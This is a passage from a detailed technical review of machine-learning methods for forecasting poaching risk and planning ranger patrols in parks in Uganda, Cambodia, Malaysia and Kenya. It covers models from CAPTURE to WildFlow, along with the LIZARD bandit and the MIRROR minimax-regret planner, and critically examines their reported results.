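| CAPTURE, 2014 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 3.52 |
| INTERCEPT, 2014 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 5.83 |
| CAPTURE, 2015 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 1.08 |
| INTERCEPT, 2015 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 3.46 |

A version of CAPTURE that used only past patrols, and so could make real forecasts, scored 1.29 in 2014 and 0.87 in 2015, when it did worse than flagging the whole park. The researchers seem to have chosen INTERCEPT's mix of trees and its voting rule using results from these same test years, so its lead is probably somewhat overstated. Both INTERCEPT and CAPTURE scored lower in 2015, when the data collection method changed, and CAPTURE lost nearly all its advantage over flagging the whole park.

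INTERCEPT outperformed the other models partly because it ignores when poaching happened. It labels a cell "attackable" if rangers found poaching there at any point in the training years, which were 2003 to 2013 for the first test. It therefore learns which places attract poachers but can learn little about how poachers react from one season to the next.

*Taking It for a Test Drive* (2017), by Gholami, Ford and colleagues, combined an ensemble of decision trees with a Markov random field, a model in which the hidden state of each cell depends on its neighbours and its own past. In the combined model, poaching in a cell could depend on poaching in neighbouring cells and on how heavily rangers had patrolled the cell in the previous year.

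The Markov model needs regular records, so the researchers used it only in cells that rangers had patrolled in every training year. One set of weights for the whole park did poorly, which suggests that poachers behave differently in different areas. They therefore divided Queen Elizabeth into 22 clusters, each around one or two patrol posts, and fitted separate weights to each. The best results came from using the Markov model only in the 15% of clusters with the most finds per kilometre (about three of the 22) and decision trees everywhere else. This hybrid beat INTERCEPT, but it could model poachers' reactions in only a small part of the park.

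### Filtering by patrol effort

The next model, iWare-E (2018), took a simpler approach to unreliable empty rows. It doesn't estimate a detection probability. It trains several models on the same records and trusts empty rows to a different degree in each. Xu and colleagues, who improved it, describe the steps:

1. Choose a series of thresholds for patrol effort. The original used 16 evenly spaced values from 0 to 7.5 kilometres. Xu and colleagues chose thresholds that leave each model a similar amount of data, with 20 models for each Ugandan park and 10 for Srepok.
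2. For each threshold, discard the empty rows with that much patrol effort or less. Keep every row with a find, however short the patrol.
3. Train one model on each filtered set.
4. Combine the models' predictions. The original averaged all the models whose threshold did not exceed the patrol effort in the cell. Xu and colleagues instead chose the weights that worked best on held-out parts of the training data.

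Consider a dataset with four rows, three for cells where patrols found nothing after 0.3, 2 and 6 kilometres, and one for a cell where they found a snare after 0.5 kilometres. Dropping empty rows with less than 1 kilometre of patrolling removes the first row, and raising the threshold to 5 kilometres removes the first two. The remaining empty rows are more trustworthy, and rows with snares make up a larger share of the data. But the filter also makes snares seem more common than they are, so the model's raw scores are safer to use for ranking cells than as probabilities.

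Xu and colleagues then replaced the trees inside iWare-E with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process predicts similar risk for cells with similar features, and it gives each prediction a variance, which is larger where the records contain few similar cells. In Murchison Falls the variance was highest in the neglected southeast. Trees can produce a variance too, but in a test on that park's data its correlation with the prediction was 0.98, so it added almost no information. For Gaussian processes the correlation was −0.20. Patrol planners can use the Gaussian process variance when they decide where to send rangers.

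The next table gives the average AUC over three test years in each park.

| Park | Trees alone | Trees with iWare-E | Gaussian processes with iWare-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Queen Elizabeth | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Srepok | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Srepok, dry season only | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Filtering by patrol effort gave most of the improvement in Uganda, where the choice between trees and Gaussian processes made no difference. Gaussian processes helped in Srepok, where finds are rarest. Scores there fell from 0.83 in 2016 and 0.85 in 2017 to 0.68 in 2018. The growing ranger force may have changed the pattern by 2018, but with about 26 finds a year, chance alone could move the score a good deal.

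CAPTURE's 0.75 in Queen Elizabeth is not comparable with the 0.72 here. Nguyen and colleagues tested on different years, scored each season and type of poaching separately, and gave the model the patrol coverage for the period it was predicting.

AUC is also a poor guide to how many of the top-ranked cells contain snares. When almost no rows record a snare, a model can raise many false alarms and still have a low false-alarm rate. Kar and colleagues therefore preferred a measure based on precision, as did the developers of the newest model.

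### WildFlow

*Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents WildFlow, the newest of these models, which builds on the occupancy formula and is trained in two stages. It uses monthly instead of three-month periods and estimates detection separately for each visit. It also treats the park as a network of cells, so patrols and poaching in one cell can affect the forecast for neighbouring cells.

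In the first stage, an encoder (a neural network) takes a month's finds, patrols and features and estimates the hidden probability of poaching in each cell. A second, small model estimates the chance that each visit finds something. Training fits both models together to make the records as probable as possible under the occupancy formula. The encoder can't forecast poaching because it needs the finds from the month in question, but it estimates where poaching actually happened in past months.

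The second stage trains a model to produce those estimates without the finds as input. It uses flow matching, a technique from image generation that learns to move a starting guess step by step towards a realistic result. Image generators usually start from random noise, but a few years of patrol records are too little data to learn everything from scratch, so WildFlow starts from a simple linear model's forecast plus a little noise.

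Suppose the linear model gives a cell a 12% chance of poaching, and the encoder estimates 27% for that month. WildFlow works with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, which are about −2 and −1 here. The flow learns to raise the log-odds by about 1 for similar cells with similar neighbours. For a new month, it starts from the linear forecast, applies the learned changes, and converts the result back into a probability.

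Kong and colleagues measured accuracy by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as a model flags more and more cells. Random guessing scores about the share of rows with a find, so scores from different parks can't be compared directly. In Murchison Falls, WildFlow averaged 0.411 over five test years, against 0.384 for the best of the six other models, a neural network that also passes information between neighbouring cells. In Queen Elizabeth, WildFlow averaged 0.205 over three years, against 0.186 for the next best model, logistic regression.

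The neighbour network beat WildFlow in Murchison Falls in 2019, by 0.526 to 0.409, and marginally in 2021. It also beat WildFlow in Queen Elizabeth in 2014, by 0.136 to 0.116, but the network's results were erratic, and it came last there in 2015. WildFlow beat logistic regression in seven of the eight years, though in one of them by only 0.003.

Kong and colleagues also tested WildFlow with parts removed. Much of its accuracy comes from allowing for missed snares. Without the detection model, its five-year average in Murchison Falls drops from 0.411 to 0.297. The flow also needs its linear starting point to improve much on logistic regression. Without that starting point, the average is 0.372, compared with 0.367 for logistic regression. Diffusion models, a related technique that the same group has used to plan patrols, averaged only 0.347.

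All these results come from the riskiest parts of the two parks. For each month, the researchers took the 20 cells with the most recorded poaching and grouped each with its neighbours, up to 25 cells per group. That makes at most 500 cells, about a tenth of Murchison Falls. They do not make clear whether the poaching counts came from earlier months or from the month being forecast. If they came from the forecast month, the choice of test cells reveals some of what the models were meant to predict. The comparison also leaves out iWare-E, so it does not show how much WildFlow improves on the version of PAWS that rangers had already tried in the field.

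The version that Kong and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026 has the same scores. It describes field pilots in Murchison Falls and Nigeria's Cross River National Park as future work, so WildFlow's published tests use only past data.

### How much of adaptation a model can learn

Most models since INTERCEPT use past patrol effort as an input, so they can learn whether poaching tends to fall or rise after heavy patrolling. That pattern describes how poachers reacted to the patrols rangers made, but a planner wants to know what poachers would do if rangers went somewhere else.

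Suppose rangers have always walked five to eight kilometres per period in each northern cell and less than one in each southern cell. The records then contain no examples of heavy patrolling in the south or light patrolling in the north. For a plan that includes either, a decision tree gives the same prediction as for the nearest recorded case, while a logistic regression extends its trend in a straight line. A Gaussian process also reports a larger variance for such plans, whereas the other two models give no sign that their predictions are guesses. This is a strong argument for using a Gaussian process even where its AUC is no better.

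Rangers also patrol more where they expect poaching, so heavy patrols and frequent finds occur together even if patrols deter poachers. A model that relies on this correlation can forecast well and still be wrong about how a change in patrols would affect poaching. Later studies have tried to estimate the deterrent effect of patrols.

CAPTURE's estimate of how poachers react to patrols can be unstable. For one type of poaching in one season, the weight on patrol coverage was −0.7 in 2011, −1.78 in 2013 and −17.39 in 2014. Raising a cell's coverage by ten percentage points cuts the predicted odds of poaching by 7% with the 2011 weight and by 82% with the 2014 weight, so a planner would draw up very different patrols from the two. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the jump as a sign that patrols affected poachers more in 2014. But each yearly model shared three of its four years of training data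 with the one before, so a tenfold change in one year more likely means that the records barely determine the weight.

In Murchison Falls, WildFlow's improvement over logistic regression was greatest in cells whose neighbours rangers had patrolled heavily, in every test year. Kong and colleagues take this as evidence that the model captures complex spatial effects such as displacement. But these cells also tended to be closer to patrol posts, where rangers search more often and the records are better, which could explain the improvement without any displacement.

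A model can also include adaptation explicitly. *A Game of Thrones* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) developed SHARP, a model for repeated laboratory games that keeps a score for each type of target. In De Nittis and Trovò's description, the score for one round is the number of successful attacks minus the number of failed ones, divided by the total, so three successes and one failure give 0.5. The average score over all rounds then changes the weights in the attacker's choice, so that after a run of successes, rewards count for more and coverage for less.

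This is close to how a hunter might learn, but park records don't contain the data it needs. Rangers record the snares they remove, which are the hunter's failures. When he succeeds, he takes the meat out of the park and leaves at most a carcass or an empty campsite. A SHARP score calculated from snare finds alone would be −1 wherever rangers found anything.

All the accuracy figures above come from tests on the following year's records, which rangers mostly collected on their usual patrols. The figures show how well a model forecasts when patrols stay much the same, so they may not hold once a new plan changes the patrols. Training on a shorter period of recent records does not solve this, because by the time a few seasons of records show how poachers reacted to the new patrols, the poachers may have moved again.

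Varying the patrols makes the records more useful. If rangers sometimes walk a neglected area thoroughly and sometimes skip a favourite one, the records begin to cover the situations that planners ask about. A random schedule like the one for the two valleys already does some of this, but it never sends rangers to a place the planner believes is worthless to poachers. Checking that belief takes extra patrol days, and rangers will often find nothing.

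## Turning a risk map into patrols

A risk map ranks the cells of a park, but rangers have to walk to those cells from a post, cross the ground in between and get back in time. A planner therefore has to choose whole routes rather than individual cells, and decide how far to trust the map, which is least reliable where rangers have rarely been.

### From cells to routes

In the version of PAWS that Xu and colleagues describe, the planner copies the grid of cells once for each time step, where a step is the time rangers need to cross one cell. Arrows lead from each cell to the same cell and its neighbours in the next copy, because rangers can stay or move on. A patrol is a path through this time-unrolled graph that starts at the post in the first copy and ends at the post in the last.

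In a row of three cells (the post, a middle cell and a far cell), a team can follow nine different routes that start and end at the post in five time steps. Only one reaches the far cell: post, middle, far, middle, post.

A real park has far too many routes to list, so the planner treats patrols as one unit of flow that enters the graph at the post in the first time step and leaves it at the post in the last. At every point in between, the flow in equals the flow out. A fixed route sends the whole unit along one path, while a mixed strategy splits it. If the team goes to the far cell on half its patrols and lingers in the middle cell on the rest, half the flow goes each way. The planner can turn any such split back into a list of routes with probabilities. In a park of 100 cells with ten time steps, where rangers can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring cells, the computer needs at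 most 4,500 numbers, one per arrow.

The flow also determines the patrol effort in each cell. Ten patrols with the even split above spend five steps in the far cell, 25 in the middle and 20 at the post. Even if all ten went to the far cell, they would spend only ten of their 50 steps there, however high its risk on the map.

For each cell, the prediction model gives the planner a curve g(c), the probability that rangers will find poaching there if they put in effort c. Xu and colleagues sample each curve at several effort levels, join the points with straight lines, and look for the flow with the highest total of g over all cells. This is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with straight-line relationships in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

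The calculation uses yes-or-no variables because the curves can get steeper before they flatten. Suppose the first kilometre in a cell adds 0.02 to the chance of a find and the second adds 0.10. Without these variables to enforce the order, the calculation would count the gain from the second kilometre and skip the first. In the researchers' tests, the value of the plans stopped improving once each curve had about 20 to 25 line segments.

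This objective doesn't reward unpredictability. If one route has the highest total, the program assigns every patrol to it, and patrols vary only when the curves flatten enough to make spreading effort worthwhile. Poachers could learn to avoid a fixed route, so *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) searches directly for the mix of patrols that does best in the worst case. The PAWS planner also assumes a separate poacher in each cell who either poaches there or stays home, so its plans don't account for poaching that moves to neighboring cells.

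### Routes that rangers can walk

A plain grid treats every step between neighbouring cells as equally easy, which led to impractical routes in early trials of PAWS. In Queen Elizabeth, one route crossed a body of water, and the rangers walked around it. On the first patrol in Malaysia, in November 2014, the planned route went north over ground so steep that the team headed northwest instead.

Fang and colleagues built a "street map" of the Malaysian forest. They kept the one-kilometre cells as targets but divided each into pieces 50 metres across, and marked the pieces on ridge lines, streams and old patrol tracks as easy to reach. They placed an access point wherever one of these features crossed the edge of a cell, then joined the access points within each cell by the path that took the least effort.

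Patrol effort is measured as the equivalent distance on flat ground. On gentle slopes, each kilometre of height gained counts as eight extra kilometres, so a three-kilometre path that climbs 300 metres uses about 5.4 of the ten kilometres a team can walk in a day. The map excludes slopes steeper than 30 degrees and adds distance for leaving a ridge. Ridges are also good places to search, because tigers and other large mammals walk along them and poachers set traps where the animals go.

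Even with the street map, there were about a trillion possible routes from a camp. The software first works out the best coverage for each cell as if teams could appear anywhere, then checks whether any mix of routes can deliver it. In the paper's example, a camp sits in one of four cells, and each of three routes covers the camp and one other cell. Coverage of 0.8 at the camp and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 elsewhere is impossible, because coverage of the other three cells can't add up to more than the camp's. The software adds that rule and recalculates, repeating the process until it finds a plan that rangers can carry out.

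Rangers' habits led to further changes. Some routes sent teams over a mountaintop, a short way down the other side and back up again. Rangers would have skipped the descent, so the researchers made mountaintops access points where a route could turn around. They also allowed for the time rangers spend recording signs, which makes a walk out and back quicker than a loop of the same length. The final plans had about 12 routes with a probability above one in a thousand. On the August 2015 patrol that the paper maps, the team mostly kept to its route. Patrol planners said that the most likely routes were close to those they would have chosen. This suggests that the routes were sensible, but also that the planners learned little from them.

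Exact routes did not suit the rangers at Srepok in Cambodia. Mongabay reported in 2020 that Xu and Milind Tambe, the Harvard professor whose lab develops PAWS, had ridden with the rangers on their motorbikes. The rangers rarely kept to one path, because they followed clues such as trampled grass. They also camped out for several nights, so the researchers decided that PAWS should suggest campsites with running water. For the field tests there, Xu and colleagues gave the rangers only the GPS coordinates of the centres of three-by-three-kilometre blocks. This lets the rangers use their tracking skills, but the planner no longer controls how much effort each cell gets, so the calculated coverage becomes a rough target. The route-planning feature was not yet ready for general release in November 2020.

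Newer planning research often uses much smaller maps. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) simulates Lobéké National Park in Cameroon as a five-by-five grid with 23 possible patrol schedules, and *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) divides Etosha National Park into nine cells. These simplified maps are reasonable for testing a learning method, but they leave out most of what made the Malaysian routes difficult.

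### Allowing for uncertain predictions

The planner described so far treats every prediction as equally reliable. The Gaussian processes inside PAWS also report a variance for each prediction, and Xu and colleagues use it to lower the value of uncertain cells:

U(c) = g(c) − β × g(c) × v(c)

Here v(c) is the variance at effort c, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and β is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the strength of the penalty. At β = 0, the planner ignores uncertainty.

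Suppose a team can visit one of two cells. The model predicts a 0.30 chance of a find in the first, which rangers know well. It predicts a 0.36 chance in the second, which is remote, but few records support that prediction.

| Cell | g | v | U at β = 0 | U at β = 0.5 | U at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.285 | 0.27 |
| Remote | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.252 | 0.144 |

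Without a penalty the team goes to the remote cell. Once β passes about 0.32, it goes to the familiar one.

Xu and colleagues report in their abstract that planning with the penalty increases the detection of snares by an average of 30%. To get this figure, they made two plans for each patrol post, one with the penalty and one without. They scored both using U, which includes the penalty, and divided the first score by the second. In the two-cell example, this ratio is 0.27 / 0.144, or about 1.88. The cautious plan therefore scores 88% higher, even though the model predicts that it will find fewer snares, 0.30 instead of 0.36.

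The cautious plan is chosen to have the highest U, so the ratio can't fall below 1, apart from small approximation errors. The plan without the penalty is chosen to have the most predicted finds. Rangers did not walk the two sets of plans to compare them, and the field tests in the same paper checked the risk predictions, not the routes. The 30% therefore measures how much the penalty changes a plan's score and is not evidence that rangers would remove 30% more snares.

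A cautious plan might still find more snares in practice. A planner who always picks the highest predictions will tend to pick those that are too high by chance, especially where data are scarce. The penalty corrects for this, though only real patrols or a good set of past records could show whether the correction is the right size. Xu and colleagues also argue that rangers want patrols on which they are fairly sure to find something, and rangers will soon stop following a planner who disregards this.

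The paper points out that the ratio also shows where better data would be useful. If it is close to 1 for a post, better data would hardly change the patrols there, while a high ratio means that the plan depends on places where the model's predictions are uncertain. Extra patrols would provide the most information in those places, but the penalty steers rangers away from them. In Murchison Falls, it steers them away from the southeast, where the variance stays high without new records, so next year's plan avoids the area again. A poacher who moved there would be safe for as long as the planner kept using the same formula.

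### Learning while patrolling

The opposite approach is to deliberately send rangers to places where the risk is uncertain. A planner must then balance exploration, which gathers information, against exploitation, which uses what the records already show. In *Dual-Mandate Patrols*, Xu, Bondi and colleagues (2021) built a simulator from real poaching data to see how much a planner loses by relying on past records alone. With 100 cells and enough rangers to protect ten, such a planner needed six years of records to accurately protect the ten most important cells.

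The first idea was to send patrols wherever the model was most uncertain. Conservation experts objected that rangers could not spend time purely on gathering data while poaching continued. The Malaysian version of PAWS had already offered a compromise by letting managers set the share of routes that cross unfamiliar ground. These routes take more effort because teams have to check the map and find water. Teams recorded 1.09 signs of human activity per kilometre on 20 kilometres of new ground, compared with about 0.82 on the other 110 kilometres, but 20 kilometres is too little to show that new ground was better.

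Xu, Bondi and colleagues treat the problem as a multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts must decide how often to try a new one instead of playing the best so far. In their algorithm, LIZARD, each play is a day's patrol and the payout is the number of cells where rangers find poaching. LIZARD sets the patrol effort for each cell in round amounts, such as half an hour, because rangers can't practically patrol for times specified to a fraction of a minute.

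With 100 cells and ten effort levels there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible patrols. Because a patrol's reward is the sum of the rewards from each cell, LIZARD only has to keep records for the 1,000 combinations of cell and effort level. For each combination it calculates an upper estimate, which is the average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks with the number of visits. Every day it chooses the efforts with the highest total upper estimate that the rangers' hours allow. A cell can therefore be chosen because its past rewards were high or because it has had so few visits that its reward is still uncertain.

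LIZARD learns faster than a standard bandit because it shares information between similar cells. It assumes that two cells with similar forest, slope, animals and distances to roads or rivers have similar rewards. Suppose rangers have visited one cell 50 times and found poaching on 10% of visits, which gives an upper estimate of about 0.13. A cell they have never entered could have any reward up to 1. If its features are similar enough to the first cell's that their rewards differ by at most 0.05, its upper estimate drops to 0.18. If a third cell is known to have a reward of 0.25, rangers never need to try the unvisited one. LIZARD also assumes that rangers never find less poaching with more effort and find none with no effort.

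Rangers mostly patrolled where they expected poaching, so past records are skewed toward those places. If a bandit algorithm counts all those visits, its uncertainty margins become tiny for the places rangers visited often and stay large for the rest, so it sends the first weeks of patrols to cells that rangers were right to avoid. LIZARD uses the old finds to set its averages but ignores the number of old visits when it sets the margins.

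The researchers prove a limit on LIZARD's regret, the number of finds that rangers lose compared with following the best plan from the first day. Over T days, regret grows no faster than T^(2/3) × (log T)^(1/3), up to a constant. When the number of days increases eightfold, this limit grows a little more than fourfold, so the average loss per day shrinks towards zero. This requires the algorithm to keep making its effort levels finer. Rangers would need fixed levels, which leave a small daily loss from rounding.

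The guarantee is of little use over the period a park manager cares about. For 25 cells, ten fixed effort levels and 500 days, one term of the bound alone is about 108,000 lost finds, although rangers could make at most 12,500. The proof also relies on wide margins. After 100 days, the margin for five visits is about 1.2, which is more than the whole range of possible payouts, so the experiments used a margin of 0.1. The case for using LIZARD in a real park therefore depends on those experiments.

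The researchers tested the algorithms in a simulator. They trained a model on patrol records from Srepok, treated its predictions as the true rewards, and ran each algorithm 30 times. The table compares LIZARD with CUCB, a bandit algorithm that learns about each cell separately. A score of 0 means the algorithm did as well as a fixed plan based on 50 days of past records, and 100 means it did as well as the best possible plan.

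| Cells and teams | LIZARD, day 200 | LIZARD, day 500 | CUCB, day 200 | CUCB, day 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cells, 1 team | 79.5 | 93.1 | 45.0 | 57.1 |
| 25 cells, 5 teams | 61.4 | 70.6 | 49.5 | 68.3 |
| 100 cells, 5 teams | 74.7 | 82.7 | 25.5 | 50.9 |
| 100 cells, 10 teams | 56.8 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 49.4 |

LIZARD scored highest in every setting, and its lead was largest in the early months. It also scored highest on purely artificial data, though its scores there were lower, from 16 to 55. The Srepok test favours LIZARD somewhat, because the model behind the simulator predicts poaching from the same kinds of features that LIZARD uses to share information between cells. This guaranteed that LIZARD's assumption that similar cells have similar payouts would hold in the test. LIZARD chooses how much patrol effort to put into each cell without checking that a route can connect the cells,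 so a park would still need a route planner.

### A poacher who never reacts

LIZARD's most important assumption is that the poacher is stochastic, meaning that chance decides whether rangers find anything on a given day, but the odds for each cell and effort level never change. De Nittis and Trovò point out that this fits poaching badly, since patrols are likely to deter or displace poachers. The opposite assumption, that an opponent can change the reward in every cell overnight, doesn't fit either, because poaching shifts slowly. De Nittis and Trovò describe a middle option, the restless bandit, in which the state of each place keeps changing, partly in response to patrols. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) similarly makes the chance of an attack depend on past patrol effort.

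If hunters do react, LIZARD will be slow to adjust. Suppose rangers found snares on 50 of their first 100 visits to the north valley, and the hunters then moved south. After another 100 visits without a find, the average for the north is still 0.25. If the upper estimate for the south is 0.2, LIZARD keeps sending patrols north. It also doesn't randomise each day's patrol, which makes the rangers easier to avoid.

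The guarantee also loses its meaning once poachers move, because it compares LIZARD with the best fixed plan against poachers who stay put. Even a plan with no regret by that measure can then be a poor one. If the reward counts finds, a patrol that removes the same hunter's snares every week gets the maximum score, while one that frightens hunters away for good soon scores nothing. The paper says poachers would need the patrol data to use the algorithm to predict patrols, but a hunter who loses his snares in the north three weeks in a row can predict patrols there without the data.

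MINION, an earlier algorithm that partly allows for an opponent who changes the rewards at will, did worse than the fixed plan in every test on the Srepok data. This is weak evidence of how it would do in a park, because the simulated poachers never changed their behaviour, so its caution could not help.

How wrong the assumption is depends on how fast hunters move. In *Randomized hotspot strategy is effective in countering bushmeat poaching by snaring*, Harmsen, Wang'ondu and colleagues (2021) offer some evidence from Soysambu, a 190-square-kilometre livestock ranch and wildlife conservancy in Kenya's Rift Valley. When they returned to one area three days after clearing it, hunters had replaced every snare. In two of three other hotspots they revisited, new snares appeared within one or two days. Over a few days, these hunters behaved much as LIZARD assumes and kept setting snares in the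 same places. The study did not follow them through months of repeated clearing.

The same team tested a risk map on the ground. They based it on the positions of 308 snares removed in earlier searches. These snares were tightly clustered, often near public roads or where bush gave way to open grassland. The team then walked another 46 kilometres to check the map, and found 2.3 snares per kilometre in the areas it marked as likely and 0.9 in the rest. Only nine of those kilometres were in the unlikely areas, so the second figure comes from about eight snares, and the researchers call the comparison tentative.

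The study tested search strategies only in a computer simulation. Harmsen and colleagues judged a field trial impractical because rangers miss so many snares that chance would hide the differences between strategies, and because hunters might stop or move during the trial. The simulation used snare positions from the 46 kilometres and compared three strategies. In a sequential search, a team visits each likely cell once. In an adjacent search, it also visits the neighbouring cells twice whenever it finds a snare. In a hotspot search, it does the same but sometimes returns to a randomly chosen known hotspot instead of moving to new ground, and does so more often as the list of hotspots grows.

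The next table gives the shares of snares found when a visit has a 20% or a 40% chance of detecting them.

| Strategy | Original snares, 20% | Replaced snares, 20% | Original snares, 40% | Replaced snares, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 20.2% | 0 | 40.2% | 0 |
| Adjacent | 23.8% | 0.8% | 46.7% | 2.2% |
| Hotspot | 23.0% | 2.6% | 44.8% | 4.0% |

The hotspot search found two to three times as many replaced snares as the adjacent search, though still very few, and it found slightly fewer of the original snares. Harmsen and colleagues call its improvement over a sequential search marginal. They also agree with Ibbett and colleagues that removing snares may not be the best use of resources on its own. The method is cheap, since a manager could run it with pins on a wall map and random numbers from a spreadsheet.

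The paper also recommends the hotspot search because hunters would find it harder to predict, but the simulation could not test this because its hunters always put their snares back in the same place as soon as the team left. Real hunters in Soysambu have an easier pattern to learn. Most rangers there work from six in the morning to six in the evening, and people can hear and see the two vehicles that patrol the ranch at night from far away. If a team picks its hotspots at random but always arrives in daylight, hunters can avoid it by working at night.

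## Planning for a poacher whose reactions are uncertain

LIZARD assumes that poachers never react to patrols. A planner who drops that assumption has to estimate how strongly they react, and park records leave a lot of room for error. CAPTURE's estimate of how much poachers avoid patrols grew tenfold in a single year. The planner can instead define a range of possible poachers, called an uncertainty set, and look for robust patrols, which do reasonably well against all of them.

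### Three ways to choose a plan

Suppose a manager has three patrol plans and knows that the local poachers are one of two types, but not which. Type 1 poachers keep returning to the same hunting grounds, while type 2 poachers move as soon as rangers appear. The table shows how many units of wildlife each plan would leave.

| Plan | Against type 1 | Against type 2 | Average at even odds | Worst case | Largest regret |
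|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 5 | 2 |

One aim is to do best on average. Plan C does this if the two types are equally likely, plan A if the manager thinks type 1 is more than 60% likely, and plan B if she thinks it is less than one third likely. Few managers could justify such precise estimates.

Worst-case planning doesn't require the probability of each poacher type. It selects the plan with the best worst-case result, which here is B, since B leaves 6 units whatever happens. If the poachers are type 1, B leaves the park with 4 fewer units than the best plan for that type would.

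Minimax regret doesn't need odds either. A plan's regret against one type of poacher is the gap between its result and the best result any plan could achieve against that type. The best possible results here are 10 against type 1 and 6 against type 2. Plan A has regrets of 0 against type 1 and 4 against type 2, plan B has 4 and 0, and plan C has 2 and 1. Plan C's largest regret is the smallest of the three, so it is the minimax regret choice.

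The manager can do better still by choosing the plan at random. If she picks A with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.8, she can expect 8.4 units against type 1 and 4.4 against type 2, each 1.6 short of the best for that type.

Worst-case planning can't distinguish between plans when none of them would stop one of the possible poachers. Suppose there is also a large gang that would empty the park under any of the three plans. Every plan then has a worst case of zero. Minimax regret still picks C, because all plans have zero regret against the gang.

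The plan that minimax regret selects depends on which other plans are on the list. If we add a plan D that leaves 14 units against type 1 and none against type 2, the largest regrets of A, B, C and D become 4, 8, 6 and 6. The rule then switches from C to A, even though it does not select D. This matters for software that searches for plans, because it can only measure regret against the plans it has found.

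### MIRROR's model of the poacher

*Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* applies this rule to patrols over several months, with an algorithm called MIRROR. The simulated park is a grid of one-kilometre cells. Each month the rangers divide a fixed amount of effort among the cells, with at most 1 unit in each. The probability that a poacher sets a snare in a cell is

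logistic(z + β × last month's effort in the cell + η × last month's effort in the neighbouring cells)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. Here z is the cell's attractiveness to poachers, β is negative and represents deterrence, and η is positive and represents displacement from nearby cells.

With z = 0 and no recent patrols, the probability is 50%. At the simulations' default of β = −5, full effort in the cell last month lowers the probability to 0.7%, and a fifth of full effort lowers it to 27%. If η were 1, full effort in a single neighbouring cell would raise it from 50% to 73%.

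Wildlife in a cell grows from month to month and falls by a set amount if a poacher put a snare there the month before. Patrol effort in the current month reduces this loss proportionally, and full effort prevents it entirely. This assumption is optimistic, since rangers found about a fifth of the dummy snares in field experiments. The rangers' score is the total wildlife at the end of the last month, so they gain nothing from finding snares in itself. A patrol that frightens poachers away for good therefore scores well, which it would not under LIZARD.

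The software receives only an interval that contains each cell's true attractiveness. In the default simulation, the interval is up to 3 wide. With an interval from −1.5 to 1.5, for example, the chance of a snare in an unpatrolled cell could be anywhere from 18% to 82%.

In these tests, the attractiveness value of each cell is uncertain, but the planner knows β and η exactly. So the published version of MIRROR protects against not knowing where poachers want to go, but assumes that rangers know how strongly poachers react to patrols. The method would also work with intervals for β and η, which would arguably be more useful because parks know least about those values.

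### A game against nature

MIRROR finds its plan by setting up a game between the rangers and an imaginary opponent called nature. Nature chooses the type of poacher that gives the rangers the most regret, and the rangers choose a plan to keep that regret small. The two lists of options start short and grow, a procedure called double oracle. With the plans in the table it goes like this:

1. The rangers start with plan A and nature with type 1. The worst poacher for plan A is type 2, against whom plan B would have been best. Type 2 and plan B join the lists.
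2. With plans A and B against both types, the rangers' best mix is half and half. Nature's is too, and the regret is 2. Against an even mix of types, the plan that leaves the most wildlife is C, with 6.5 units, so C joins the list.
3. With all three plans, the rangers use A one time in five and C otherwise. Nature picks type 1 with probability 0.6, and the regret is 1.6. Neither side can improve by adding anything, so the search stops.

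The rangers' half of the search only has to find the plan that leaves the most wildlife, on average, against nature's mix of poachers. The best achievable result against each poacher doesn't depend on the rangers' plan, so this plan also has the lowest average regret.

In a simulated park, a plan is a rule that sets the effort in every cell given the month, the wildlife and last month's patrols. There are infinitely many such rules, so MIRROR can't look up the best one in a table and instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. One neural network proposes an allocation of effort, a second estimates how much wildlife will result, and training adjusts the first to propose allocations with higher estimates. The researchers call the program that plans for the rangers the agent oracle.

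The nature oracle's problem is harder because changing the poacher changes the results of both the rangers' current plan and the best alternative. The program therefore has to search for a poacher and the best reply to him together. It trains one network that takes the cells' attractiveness as an input, alternating between adjusting the reply, the poacher and both.

Neither oracle is perfect. The researchers noticed that a patrol rule trained for one poacher sometimes did worse against that poacher than a rule trained for someone else. They therefore added parameter perturbation. Whenever nature proposes a new poacher, the software makes several slightly altered copies, trains a rule for each and adds all the rules to the rangers' list. Poor rules do little harm because the rangers' best mix gives them no weight, but training and scoring the extra rules takes time.

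The researchers prove that the search ends after finitely many rounds with a mix whose largest regret is as close to the minimum as the user asks. The proof requires both oracles to find true best replies. In practice they don't, which is why MIRROR uses parameter perturbation. The researchers also stop the search after ten rounds to save time. The theorem therefore supports the design of MIRROR but doesn't guarantee the quality of any particular plan it produces.

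### How MIRROR did in simulation

The simulated parks had 25 to 100 cells, about the area that rangers can reach from one post. The default was 25 cells, five units of effort and a horizon of five months. The researchers compared MIRROR with four other planners. One assumed every cell's attractiveness was at the middle of its interval, and another patrolled at random. The other two came from an existing robust method that trains against an opponent, one aiming at the worst case and one at regret. The researchers varied the horizon, park size, strength of deterrence, spread of the animals, patrol budget and interval width, running 30 trials per setting. MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret in every setting. Its lead grew with longer horizons, where the other planners' regret rose much faster. Planning a month's patrols takes 5 to 15 hours of computing, which a park could manage.

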